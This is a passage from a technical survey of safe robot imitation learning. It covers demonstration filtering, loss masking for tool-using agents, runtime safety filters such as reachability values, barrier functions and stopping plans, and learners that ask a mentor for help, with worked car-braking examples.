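CUPID adds up a step's influence on all the actions in a rollout, whereas QoQ uses only the strongest match. Suppose a step showing a good grasp has similarities of 0.9, −0.4 and −0.4 to validation steps for grasping, reaching and lifting, and a vague movement has a similarity of 0.2 to each. The grasp averages 0.03 and the vague movement 0.2, so averaging would favour the vague movement, while the maximum favours the grasp.

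QoQ then averages the scores over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the highest averages. When Lee and colleagues selected individual steps instead, they got too many steps of grasping and too few of reaching for the object. In a banana-grasping experiment, replacing either the maximum or whole-trajectory selection lowered the policy's success rate.

The training data for this experiment contained 60 successful and 40 failed trajectories, and QoQ kept 60 of the 100. The resulting policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 56.7% for the best baseline, which selected steps by their similarity to the validation set. In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories, QoQ kept half, and the resulting policy reached 99.2% success, compared with 76.0% for the best baseline. Lee and colleagues did not compare QoQ with the full CUPID or Demo-SCORE methods.

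In both experiments, the researchers kept as many trajectories as there were successes in the training data. An engineer who knows this number often also knows which trajectories failed and could delete those. A test with no failed trajectories is more informative. From 80 demonstrations of moving other objects, QoQ selected the 40 most useful for moving a banana, and the resulting policy succeeded 93.3% of the time.

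These tests used held-out successful demonstrations for validation, so they needed no rollouts. Lee and colleagues used the policy's own runs only in a cabinet-opening task, where 5 runs succeeded and 15 failed. They scored the training data separately against the successes and the failures, weighted each score by the number of runs, and subtracted the failure score from the success score. They kept 100 of the 150 trajectories, and the policy retrained on those opened the cabinet more often than one trained on all the data.

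### Losing the recoveries

A filter that removes trajectories with mistakes can also remove the only examples of how to correct them. For example, the 160 demonstrations for Figure-8 came in four levels of quality, and the lower levels included retries and recoveries. Agia and colleagues note that engineers sometimes collect such demonstrations deliberately to make a policy more robust. CUPID tended to filter out the lower levels, and the success rate rose.

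Removing demonstrations that contain a mistake and a recovery can raise the success rate, because a cloned policy copies both. Suppose the operator drops the rope and picks it up again in 10% of demonstrations. A policy trained on all the demonstrations drops the rope in 10% of runs by imitation and in another 2% through its own errors. If it recovers four times out of five, it fails in 2.4% of runs. A policy trained without the demonstrations that include a drop loses the rope in only 2% of runs but never picks it up, so it fails in 2%. The filter appears to help, but if a more slippery rope raises the rate of the policy's own errors from 2% to 5%, the filtered policy fails in 5% of runs and the unfiltered one in 3%.

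Demo-SCORE is especially likely to discard recoveries. Its network receives the robot's state but not the action, so it cannot distinguish a mistake from a later correction in a similar state. If the original policy usually failed after entering such states, a demonstration that passes through them will score low even if it ends well. Chen and colleagues warn that their method may reduce the range of states the policy can handle, and they recommend it only for the final stage of training. Filtering short chunks instead of whole demonstrations gave a similar success rate, 93.4%, on the square-nut task. Filtering chunks could keep the good parts of a long demonstration, but a chunk that begins after a mistake may still score low.

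CUPID takes actions into account and can give a recovery a high score, but only if the rollouts include situations where that recovery matters. It adds up the scores of all the steps in a demonstration, so a harmful mistake can cancel out a useful correction. It also estimates the effect of removing each demonstration separately. If two demonstrations show the same rare recovery, removing either one may make little difference, so both can have low scores and the filter may drop both.

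### Copying the recovery without the mistake

If training can treat a mistake and the recovery from it differently, there is no need to keep or drop the whole trajectory. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that use software tools, for example to change a customer's order. When a tool call fails, the call and its error message remain in the text that the model reads, but training rewards the model only for predicting the valid actions that follow.

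This technique, loss masking, is weighted behaviour cloning with a weight of 1 for each action to copy and 0 for each action that serves only as context. Each copied action adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss. Suppose an agent looks up a customer by email and receives the error "user not found". It asks for the customer's name and postcode, finds the account, and cancels the order. The probabilities below are invented, and each action counts as one unit, although the real loss is calculated over each action's tokens.

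| Recorded action | Mask | Probability under the model | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the email address | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ask for name and postcode | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Look up name and postcode | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Cancel the order | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

Without the mask, the failed lookup would add 0.69 to the loss, and training would make the model more likely to repeat that lookup. With the mask, the request for the name and postcode contributes most to the loss, so training mainly strengthens that response to the error. Deleting the failed lookup instead of masking it would remove the reason for the request, and the model might learn to ask every customer for a postcode at the start.

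Hu and colleagues set the mask to 1 only if the action was valid, relied on information the agent could see, and belonged to a trajectory that completed the task. Only 10% of the 34,772 interactions in their main collection contained an approved action after an error, so they also generated tasks that required recoveries. The complete method improved all five models they trained, but they did not test masking separately. In the closest comparison, using their checks instead of looser rules for choosing which actions to copy raised the average score on three benchmarks from 65.2% to 68.0%, with one training run per version.

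The same idea could apply to a car. Suppose a driver coasts at 20 m/s until the car is 30 m from the wall, then brakes at 7 m/s² and stops just in time. If the steps between 60 and 30 m were masked, the policy would learn how to brake from 30 m without learning to arrive there at full speed.

The mask is harder to place for a robot than for a software agent, because physical mistakes don't produce error messages. Someone has to decide when the mistake began, which may be well before its effects are visible. If the driver hits the wall, there is no recovery to copy, and Hu and colleagues' rule would exclude the whole trajectory.

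### What the rollouts cost and what they miss

Chen and colleagues used 400 rollouts per task in simulation and 100 to 125 on the real robot. In the square-nut task, 80 rollouts were enough for an average success rate of 92.0%. CUPID used 100 in simulation and 25 on the real robot, although its rankings for the Transport task were still changing between 50 and 100 rollouts. Engineers often run a policy many times to evaluate it anyway, so the extra robot time may be small. But CUPID's calculations take about as much computing as training the policy.

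Some of these rollouts have to fail. The original policy succeeds 44% of the time on Bookshelf, so about 14 of 25 rollouts fail, and on TuckBox all 25 failed. Such failures are acceptable when the worst result is a fallen book, but crashing a real car to get a training signal is not, so a car's failures would have to come from a simulator.

Success rate also treats all failures alike. Suppose one policy completes 90 of 100 runs and safely runs out of time in the other 10, while a second completes 95 and breaks a glass in the other 5. With a return of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the second policy has the higher average, 0.90 against 0.80. If breaking a glass had a return of −20, the second policy's average would be −0.05. CUPID's formula allows such a return, but Agia and colleagues did not test returns that distinguish between kinds of failure.

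Penalising severe failures more heavily would not help if the rollouts contain none. If a policy breaks a glass in 1% of runs, there is a 78% chance that 25 rollouts include no breakage and a 37% chance that 100 include none. CUPID would then have no evidence that the demonstrations that led to this behaviour are dangerous.

Even when a severe failure occurs, the label does not show when it became unavoidable. CUPID multiplies every action in a failed run by the same −1, including sensible actions before the mistake and the best possible braking after it. A successful run that nearly ended in a crash has the same return as one that was never in danger. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents data curation alongside runtime monitoring, which looks for signs of impending failure while the policy is running.

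## How can a running policy be stopped while recovery is still possible?

Better training data makes dangerous actions rarer, but it doesn't stop a policy from carrying out the ones it still proposes. A safety filter checks each proposed action while the robot is running and replaces it if necessary. It has three parts: a value that measures how safe a state is, a threshold for that value, and a fallback controller that takes over when an action would push the value below the threshold. The filter must act early enough for the fallback to prevent the failure, but not so early that it interrupts work that was going well.

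### The value of a state

For the car approaching the wall, a suitable value is the distance d to the wall minus the shortest stopping distance at speed v:

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b),

where b is the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce. This is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s with b = 8 m/s², V is 5 m when the car is 30 m from the wall and −5 m when it is 20 m away. A negative value means that the car can no longer stop in time.

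When the car brakes with deceleration a, the margin V changes at the rate −v(1 − a/b). Full braking (a = b) makes this rate zero, so the fallback preserves the margin left when it takes over. Coasting uses up a metre of margin for every metre travelled. An imitator that brakes at 5 m/s² uses up three-eighths of a metre per metre, so a 5 m margin runs out after 13.3 m.

The filter has to check at least one step ahead. Suppose it runs every tenth of a second and the margin is 1 m. If it checks only the current state, it lets the car coast for another step. The car moves 2 m closer, leaving a margin of −1 m. Filters therefore often predict the state the proposed action leads to and accept the action only if that state's value is above the threshold.

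With a perfect model, the threshold could be zero. But if the real brakes slow the car at only 7 m/s² instead of 8, it needs another 3.6 m to stop from 20 m/s and another 14.3 m from 40 m/s. A fixed threshold of 5 m would cover this error at 20 m/s but not at 40 m/s.

### The reachability recursion

Most systems have no such simple formula, but the same value follows from a general recursion. As in SAFE-GIL, ℓ(s) is a margin that is negative in failure states, and f(s, a) is the state that follows from action a. Nakamura and colleagues write the reachability value as

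V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

A state's value is the smaller of its own safety margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach next. The fallback controller chooses the action that leads to that best state.

To solve the recursion, a computer can start with V = ℓ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round extends the lookahead by one step. For a car 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the value starts at 25 m. With steps of 0.1 s, it falls to 9 m after ten rounds, 1 m after twenty, and zero after twenty-five, when the lookahead is long enough to include the car coming to rest at the wall.

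The car's state consists of two numbers, so a table with 100 entries for each needs only 10,000 cells. A table for the angles of a seven-joint arm would need 10¹⁴. For larger systems, engineers train a neural network to approximate V, and they usually add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

The discount guarantees that the equation has a single solution, but it changes the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states. Suppose a failure with a margin of −1 has become unavoidable, while every state before it has a margin of 1. With γ = 0.9, the state six steps before the failure has a value of −0.06, but the state seven steps before it has a value of +0.04. A filter with a threshold of zero would treat the second state as recoverable, although the failure is already unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, the same mistake first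 appears 69 steps before the failure. γ therefore has to be close enough to 1 to cover the longest delay between losing control and the resulting failure.

### The barrier condition

A filter that switches to full braking at the last moment is abrupt. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the margin may shrink. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. If f(x, u) is now the rate of change of the state under command u, then every state in the set must allow at least one command for which

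∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall no faster than α times its current value per second, so h can approach zero but never cross it. The filter chooses the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies the condition.

For the car, V can serve as h, and the condition becomes a ≥ b(1 − αh/v). With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires at least 2 m/s² of braking at a margin of 15 m, 6 m/s² at 5 m and 8 m/s² at zero. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. Distance alone would not work as h because the brakes change the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so the car could enter states where nothing the driver does can satisfy the condition.

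Mitio Nagumo published an older condition in 1942. It applies only at the edge of the safe set, where the motion must not point outward. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) apply it to robot arms with cameras. Their safe set contains the arm positions from which the goal object is visible and the policy's image encoder recognises it. If the policy moves the arm toward the edge, a recovery controller steers it back.

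They claim that from any state in this set, the policy achieves its best possible success rate. The argument assumes that the arm can immediately move in any direction, so an arm at the edge can always turn back. This rules out the momentum that makes the car's state irrecoverable. The argument also assumes that recognising the goal is enough for the policy to perform at its best, though even then it may sometimes fail. In 20 trials on a real arm, one policy's success rate rose from 55% to 85% with the recovery controller switched on.

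### Keeping a stopping plan in reserve

If a robot's geometry and surroundings are known, the filter doesn't need to calculate V for every state. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, check only the plan that the robot is about to carry out. The imitation policy proposes a sequence of actions, of which the robot will execute the first 8 or 16. The filter then runs two tests:

- It checks that the robot will not hit anything while executing these actions.
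- It searches for a stopping manoeuvre that can safely follow the last of them.

If both tests succeed, the robot executes the actions and the filter stores the new stopping manoeuvre. Otherwise, the robot follows the manoeuvre stored in the previous round. The robot therefore always has a verified way to stop, provided it had one at the start.

Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy plans to brake at 5 m/s² for the next 0.8 s. This would leave the car 15.6 m from the wall at 16 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 16 m, so the second test fails, even though the planned actions cause no collision. The car immediately begins its stored emergency stop and comes to rest 5 m from the wall.

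A robot's plan lists separate positions, and checking only those could miss a thin obstacle between two of them. RAIL calculates a volume that contains every point the arm could touch as it moves between them. It bounds each joint's movement using the largest acceleration in the demonstrations plus a small allowance, so the volume is not guaranteed to cover the arm's path if a joint accelerates harder than that.

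The guarantee also requires the filter to have the robot's true state and the position of every object, and to predict accurately where the planned actions will lead. In the hardware test, obstacles had to remain still. Under these conditions, a short check is enough to rule out later collisions, because an arm that has stopped among stationary obstacles will not hit anything.

In simulation, RAIL eliminated collisions. In a maze task, Jung and colleagues deliberately imposed safety rules that the training data violated. The unfiltered diffusion policy always reached the goal but broke the rules in 85% of runs. With RAIL, 97% of runs in the medium maze reached the goal without a violation. The planner that supplies the stopping manoeuvres succeeded in only 58% of runs when it had to find the whole route itself.

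The second task was to pick up a can surrounded by clutter, and the policies had learned to push the clutter aside. RAIL reduced the diffusion policy's overall success from 78% to 68% but raised the share of runs that were both successful and free of violations from 58% to 68%. The average run took nearly twice as many steps because the policy kept proposing plans that the filter rejected. For ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), another imitation policy, RAIL reduced both overall success, from 74% to 58%, and success without violations, from 62% to 58%.

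Jung and colleagues then trained several versions of each policy. RAIL raised violation-free success by an average of 9 percentage points for diffusion policies that executed 8 actions at a time, but lowered it by 7 points for ACT policies that executed 16. A longer sequence gives the filter fewer chances to accept the good part of a plan, which may explain some of the difference.

### Slowing down without leaving the path

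A filter can prevent a collision but still make the task fail. If it pushes a robot's arm sideways to avoid a person's hand, the camera shows a view that was not in the demonstrations, and the policy may be unable to continue. The filter has then caused covariate shift, the same problem that makes imitation policies fail on their own.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing only the robot's speed. Its path-consistent filter, PACS, fits a smooth trajectory through the policy's planned positions. Up to 1,000 times a second, it adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path and calculates all the space that the robot could occupy before it stops, as well as the space that the person could reach in that time. If the two do not overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed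 the check. The policy receives only images and joint angles, which give no direct information about speed, so slowing the robot does not produce unfamiliar inputs.

The guarantee covers moving people but requires limits on how fast they can move and accelerate. If a person's hand can move at 2 m/s and the robot arm takes 0.2 s to stop, the filter has to allow for 0.4 m of hand movement in addition to the arm's own. The sensors' errors and delays must also stay within known limits, as must the difference between the arm's planned and actual motion.

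Contact is still possible even when these conditions hold. For tasks where the person and robot should not touch, the filter guarantees that the robot will be stationary if they do. For tasks that involve contact, it limits the robot's kinetic energy. The limit was 0.265 joules for an ordinary impact with a hand, 0.014 joules if the hand could be trapped, and 0.001 joules for a fork near a person's face.

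The table compares the two filters. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model. Jung and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation, while Römer and colleagues ran 30 trials per setting on a real robot arm.

| Source | Task and policy | Success without filter | Violation-free success without filter | Violation-free success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Medium maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 97% |
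| Jung and colleagues | Large maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 95% |
| Jung and colleagues | Can in clutter, diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| Jung and colleagues | Can in clutter, ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% |
| Römer and colleagues | Sorting blocks beside a person, diffusion policy | 77% | 0% | 80% |
| Römer and colleagues | Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Römer and colleagues | Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 0% | 80% |
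| Römer and colleagues | Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 0% | 63% |

Römer and colleagues count a violation whenever the robot moves too fast to rule out a harmful contact, given everywhere the person could reach, so the zeros do not mean that the robot hit someone in every run. The unfiltered policies were in violation 56% of the time.

On the sorting task, a filter based on a control barrier function reached 43% success, compared with 80% for PACS. The filter often pushed the arm out of the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy had difficulty bringing it back.

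In simulation, PACS had an average success rate of about 70% across three tasks, almost the same as with its safety checks switched off, but the robot's original controller reached 91%. Most of this gap probably came from converting the policy's commands into joint movements, which PACS needs to plan its path. The policies on the real arm already issued joint commands, so no conversion was needed. In a sorting test with no person nearby, the policy succeeded 93% of the time both when PACS planned a smooth trajectory and when the commands went straight to the arm's controller. The planning cut the average time from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds.

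Slowing down along the path works if the obstacle eventually moves. If someone leaves a box in the way, the robot will stop in front of it and wait. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to later work.

### When stopping does not help

RAIL and PACS both assume that a stationary robot is safe. That is reasonable for avoiding collisions, but an arm that stops while holding an open bag upside down will still spill the contents. No one has a simple formula for the positions and speeds at which a spill becomes unavoidable.

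A latent safety filter learns this boundary from camera images. Nakamura and colleagues first train a world model, which compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state will change after an action. They then train a classifier on labelled images to recognise failures, such as sweets on the table. The classifier's output replaces ℓ in the recursion. Reinforcement learning solves the recursion inside the world model, so the fallback controller can learn to avoid spills without causing real ones.

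The idea was tested on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a task for which the true boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states could be calculated. The filter saw only images and the car's heading. It missed about 1.4% of the states from which a collision was unavoidable and raised a false alarm in 2.7% of the recoverable ones. A learned filter with access to the car's exact position missed 5.0% and raised false alarms in 1.0%.

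A correct alarm is useful only if the fallback can then keep the car safe. The image-based fallback did so from 240 of 250 recoverable starting states. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter misclassified states as irrecoverable if turning right was the only escape.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen. The reachability value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised success from 64% to 80%. With so few runs, chance could explain some or all of the difference.

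A competing filter estimated the discounted risk of a future failure and intervened when the risk exceeded a limit. With a limit of 0.1, blocks fell in 28% of runs. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced this only to 22% and left 70% of runs unfinished.

For the real bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled the contents. They also trained an intentionally bad policy on demonstrations of a dangerous way to lift the bag, which they sealed to prevent spills. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of the contents, and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth about a quarter of the bag. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

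The same filter worked when the bag or tablecloth was a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills with two of three bags of another brand. These were stiffer, and the world model had never observed how they moved. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the system as a whole. That would require an accurate world model, an accurate failure classifier and a correct solution to the recursion, all of which they learn from limited data.

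### When the world model is wrong

A world model can be wrong without any visible sign. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) changed a simulated driving task by adding a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A standard latent filter overestimated how much room the car had and intervened too late to prevent a collision.

One common safeguard is to train several prediction networks and act cautiously when their predictions differ. It did not help here because all the networks were trained on the same data and made the same mistake. Another filter adjusted its threshold based on whether its safety values were consistent with one another. They were consistent only because they all came from the same faulty model.

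Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's prediction error at every step, as the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one that the encoder calculates from the new image. They use recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within this radius. If the model predicts that the car will have a margin of 3 m after the next step, but its recent predictions have been wrong by up to 4 m, the worst case is a margin of −1 m, so the fallback takes over.

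The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that keeps the long-run rate of misses near a target. A miss is a step on which the prediction error exceeds the radius. If the target is 10% and the step size of the adjustment is 0.05, each miss lowers the working miss rate by 0.045, which tends to widen the radius. Each hit raises it by 0.005, which lets the radius shrink. The adjustments cancel at one miss for every nine hits. A fixed upper limit on the radius keeps the search from including latent states that make no physical sense.

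In the slippery zone, the radius grew as soon as the errors appeared, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal prove that with high probability, the share of steps with a miss stays below

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ),

where α is the target miss rate, α_traj is an allowance for the upper limit on the radius, λ is the adjustment's step size and T is the number of steps. With α = 0.1, α_traj = 0.05 and λ = 0.05, the bound is 34% for a run of 100 steps and 17% for one of 1,000.

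This theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. These large errors could all occur just before a collision. The theorem also assumes that the new run comes from the same conditions as the runs used to set the upper limit, so it doesn't cover a run through a slippery zone if none of those runs included one. The filter corrects only the next predicted state. The safety value of that state still assumes that the car will behave normally afterwards, even if the slippery zone continues.

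### Learning where one policy succeeds

The filters so far estimate whether some controller could still prevent a failure. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, estimate where one particular policy will succeed. The recursion then uses the policy's own next action instead of the best available one:

Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a and π is the policy. For the imitator that brakes at only 5 m/s², the margin at 20 m/s is already −10 m when the car is 30 m from the wall. The filter must correct this imitator earlier than a filter that can call on full braking.

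In TAIL-Safe, h combines three scores, which measure whether the camera can see the target object, whether the view resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp the object. A small network sets their weights, because a hidden object is a bad sign while the arm approaches but normal once the gripper has closed around it. With equal weights, the method recognised no safe trajectories.

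Ahmed and Begum find the boundary without breaking anything by running the policy in a digital twin of the workspace, which they build from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They run the policy about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and noise, and about 40% of the runs fail. On the real robot, if Q is negative for a proposed action, the filter changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. It takes up to ten steps and typically needs two or three.

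Detecting an unsafe action proved easier than correcting it. A conventional barrier network identified unsafe states almost as well as TAIL-Safe, but its output was nearly flat throughout the unsafe region, so it gave little indication of which way to change the action. Only 7% of its corrections produced an action that a reference model classified as safe. TAIL-Safe trains Q to slope downward around demonstrated actions so that the slope can guide corrections. Measuring disagreement among five policies was hardly better than guessing, because they tended to choose the same wrong action.

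TAIL-Safe classified 0.84% of unsafe states as safe and 1.58% of safe states as unsafe. The second error rate would produce roughly one false alarm in a run of about 78 steps. With objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30°, the original policy succeeded in 20–25% of runs, and TAIL-Safe raised this to 100% in simulation and on a real arm. Some of the original policy's reported rates cannot be exact, since 25% of 50 runs is not a whole number. With only 50 real runs per task, all successful, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence.

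Ahmed and Begum describe the result as an empirical assurance. It applies only while the real scene stays within the range of disturbances tested in the twin. The twin does not model contact forces, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. The three scores also don't measure what the arm hits on its way. If the policy knocks over a glass and then picks up the right object, TAIL-Safe can count the run as safe.

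### Choosing among the policy's own actions

In a world with random disturbances, every policy may fail eventually, so the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every state. This makes it useless for comparing them. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, compare how the chance of survival declines over time. For a given policy, the probability of having avoided failure for t steps from state x is approximately

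c · φ(x) · γᵗ

when t is large. The number γ is the long-run survival rate per step and φ(x) is the relative safety of the starting state. Here γ is not a discount factor chosen by the engineer but a property of the robot and its policy.

Suppose a robot carries a bowl. At each step, a firm grip has a 4% chance of becoming loose. With a loose grip, the robot has an 11% chance of dropping the bowl and a 9% chance of regaining a firm grip. Otherwise, the grip stays the same. The long-run survival rate is 98% per step, and a firm grip is twice as safe as a loose one. After 100 steps, the chance that the robot still holds the bowl is about 15% if it started with a firm grip and 7% if it started with a loose one. A state in which the bowl is certain to fall within a few steps has a relative safety of zero.

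EigenSafe learns a version of φ that also scores actions. At each step, it draws 50 actions from the imitation policy, ranks them by safety, and executes the tenth best. The top-ranked action is a worse choice because it may be an unusual one whose high score is an error.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. They used 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures, and ran each setting 20 times. Choosing higher-ranked actions generally improved safety and task success, except at the top of the ranking. Choosing the tenth-best action worked better than using a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. In one run without the selection step, the score dropped when the gripper took a precarious hold, well before the almonds spilled.

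This procedure has no threshold and no separate fallback, so the robot will carry out one of the 50 actions even if all of them lead to a spill. The theory linking the score to the true probability of survival assumes that the learned score is accurate, which requires recorded failures. It also assumes that the robot can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. The score describes the mixture of behaviour in the recordings, so it may not match the robot's safety once the selection step changes its behaviour.

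### Going back to a checkpoint

A robot can undo its recent movements instead of stopping or correcting a single action. Rewind-IL returns the robot to a verified checkpoint, an earlier state from which it can try again. This suits an arm that has missed its grasp or moved into an unfamiliar position, because the policy resumes from a familiar state.

However, moving the arm back to the checkpoint does not undo changes to the objects around it. A cup that the gripper has pushed aside stays where it is, and rewinding cannot repair a broken glass or put spilled liquid back into a bottle. The robot also needs a clear path back and enough time to take it. For example, a car that is 20 m from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s cannot reverse to where it was a second earlier.

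### Building the correction into training

A policy trained without a filter does not learn from having its actions overridden. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) therefore makes the correction part of the policy. A safety layer maps each of the network's proposed actions to one in a set of safe actions, and the network learns with this layer in place. A second network learns to distinguish the resulting behaviour from the demonstrations, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable.

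The method tests a limited number of actions to find safe ones. An action is safe if a fallback manoeuvre can still prevent a collision afterwards, even if other road users behave in the worst way the model allows. The method then extends each result to nearby actions, using a limit on how quickly the safety margin can change as the action changes. For example, if an action leaves a margin of 2 m and the margin changes by at most 4 m per unit of action, every action within half a unit is also safe. The guarantee depends on this limit, the vehicle model and the assumed worst behaviour of other road users.

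Geiger and Straehle prove that the imitation error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task if the layer is present during training. If engineers add it only afterwards, the error can grow with the square of the length. As in ordinary behaviour cloning, this happens because the policy reaches unfamiliar states, but here an override takes it there rather than its own mistake. The layer prevents collisions in both cases as long as its assumptions hold, so the difference is in how well the policy imitates the driver.

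Interleaved projected gradient descent, a method from October 2026, changes the training target instead. It projects the policy's action onto the safe set by finding the closest safe action, then trains the policy by regression toward that action. Suppose a car is 33.3 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy proposes to brake at 5 m/s². At a constant braking rate, the car needs 6 m/s² to stop in time, so the training target becomes 6 m/s².

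Regression brings the policy closer to safe actions but seldom reproduces them exactly. If the trained policy brakes at 5.9 m/s² instead of 6, the car hits the wall at about 2.6 m/s. To prevent such crashes, engineers must either set the training target further inside the safe set, by more than the largest error the network can make, or keep a filter on while the policy runs.

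## When should a policy ask for help?

If engineers have neither a dynamics model nor recorded failures to build a safety filter from, the policy can ask a person what to do. Nobody can answer at every step, so the policy needs a rule for when to ask, and that rule must work before the policy has encountered the danger.

### Why trial and error fails

Learning theory usually measures success by regret, the difference between the reward a reference policy would earn and the reward the learner earns. Standard algorithms keep regret low by trying every action often enough to find the best one. If an action turns out badly, the learner avoids it and makes up the loss.

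*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses an example with two actions to show why this fails when errors are permanent. One action leads to a state called Heaven, where the reward is high at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low forever. The learner can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the two actions. Whichever one it picks could be the one that leads to Hell, and a learner that picks at random ends up there half the time.

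Theorists usually avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the learner returns to the start after each run, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, a learner in Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that earlier formal work on imitation learning covered only tasks that restart.

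### Average and total risk

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the learner never restarts but can ask a mentor. At each step, it observes the state and either acts or asks, in which case the mentor shows the action they would take. Let μ_t(x, y) be the chance that action y in state x avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through a run of T steps is then the product

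μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The learner's regret is the mentor's product of probabilities minus the learner's own, with both calculated on the states the learner visits. The learner never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

The goal is for total regret to go to zero as T grows. Most learning guarantees only show that average regret per step goes to zero, which isn't enough here. Suppose the learner adds a risk of 1/√T at each step. The risk per step is 1% in a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1% in a run of a million, so the average goes to zero. But the chance of surviving 10,000 steps at 1% each is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the chance of surviving the longer run is even lower. For the total risk to go to zero, the risk per step has to fall faster than 1/T. If it is 1/T^1.5, the total is about 1% over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million.

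The guarantee compares the total risk of runs with different planned lengths T. The learner knows T in advance and takes less risk per step when T is larger. Within a single run, the total risk cannot shrink, because each step can only add to it.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

An answer from the mentor is useful only if it also applies to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. If π^m is the mentor's policy, there must be a number L such that for any two states x and x′,

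|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side compares, in state x, the action the mentor would take there with the action the mentor would take in x′. If L is 0.01 per metre, copying what the mentor did 2 m further back adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which a learner asks for help goes to zero, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run on some problems, even with a perfectly safe mentor. They divide a line of states into sections and decide separately for each section which of two actions is safe. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the run lasts a million steps. Each wrong action then adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. A learner that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in them half the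 time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which gives it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of states to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "brake when closer than some distance" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes at 60 m and coasts at 40 m. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the states are also spread out rather than concentrated on a few points. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, is enough without this condition.

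The learner then follows a simple procedure:

1. At randomly chosen steps, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy at random in proportion to its weight.
3. Before taking the proposed action, find the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that same action. If it is too far away, ask.

Suppose the learner proposes to coast when it is 40 m from the wall. The mentor has braked at 41 m and has never coasted closer than 65 m. The learner asks for help because the mentor's answer at 41 m, though only 1 m away, does not support coasting.

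The weights limit how many wrong actions the learner takes, and the distance check limits the harm of each one by allowing only actions that the mentor chose in a similar state. For a state with n dimensions, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms, and the number of queries is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a car whose state is its distance and speed, n is 2, so a run must be 32 times longer to halve the bound on regret and about 1,000 times longer to halve the bound on the share of steps with a query.

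### Getting the task done as well

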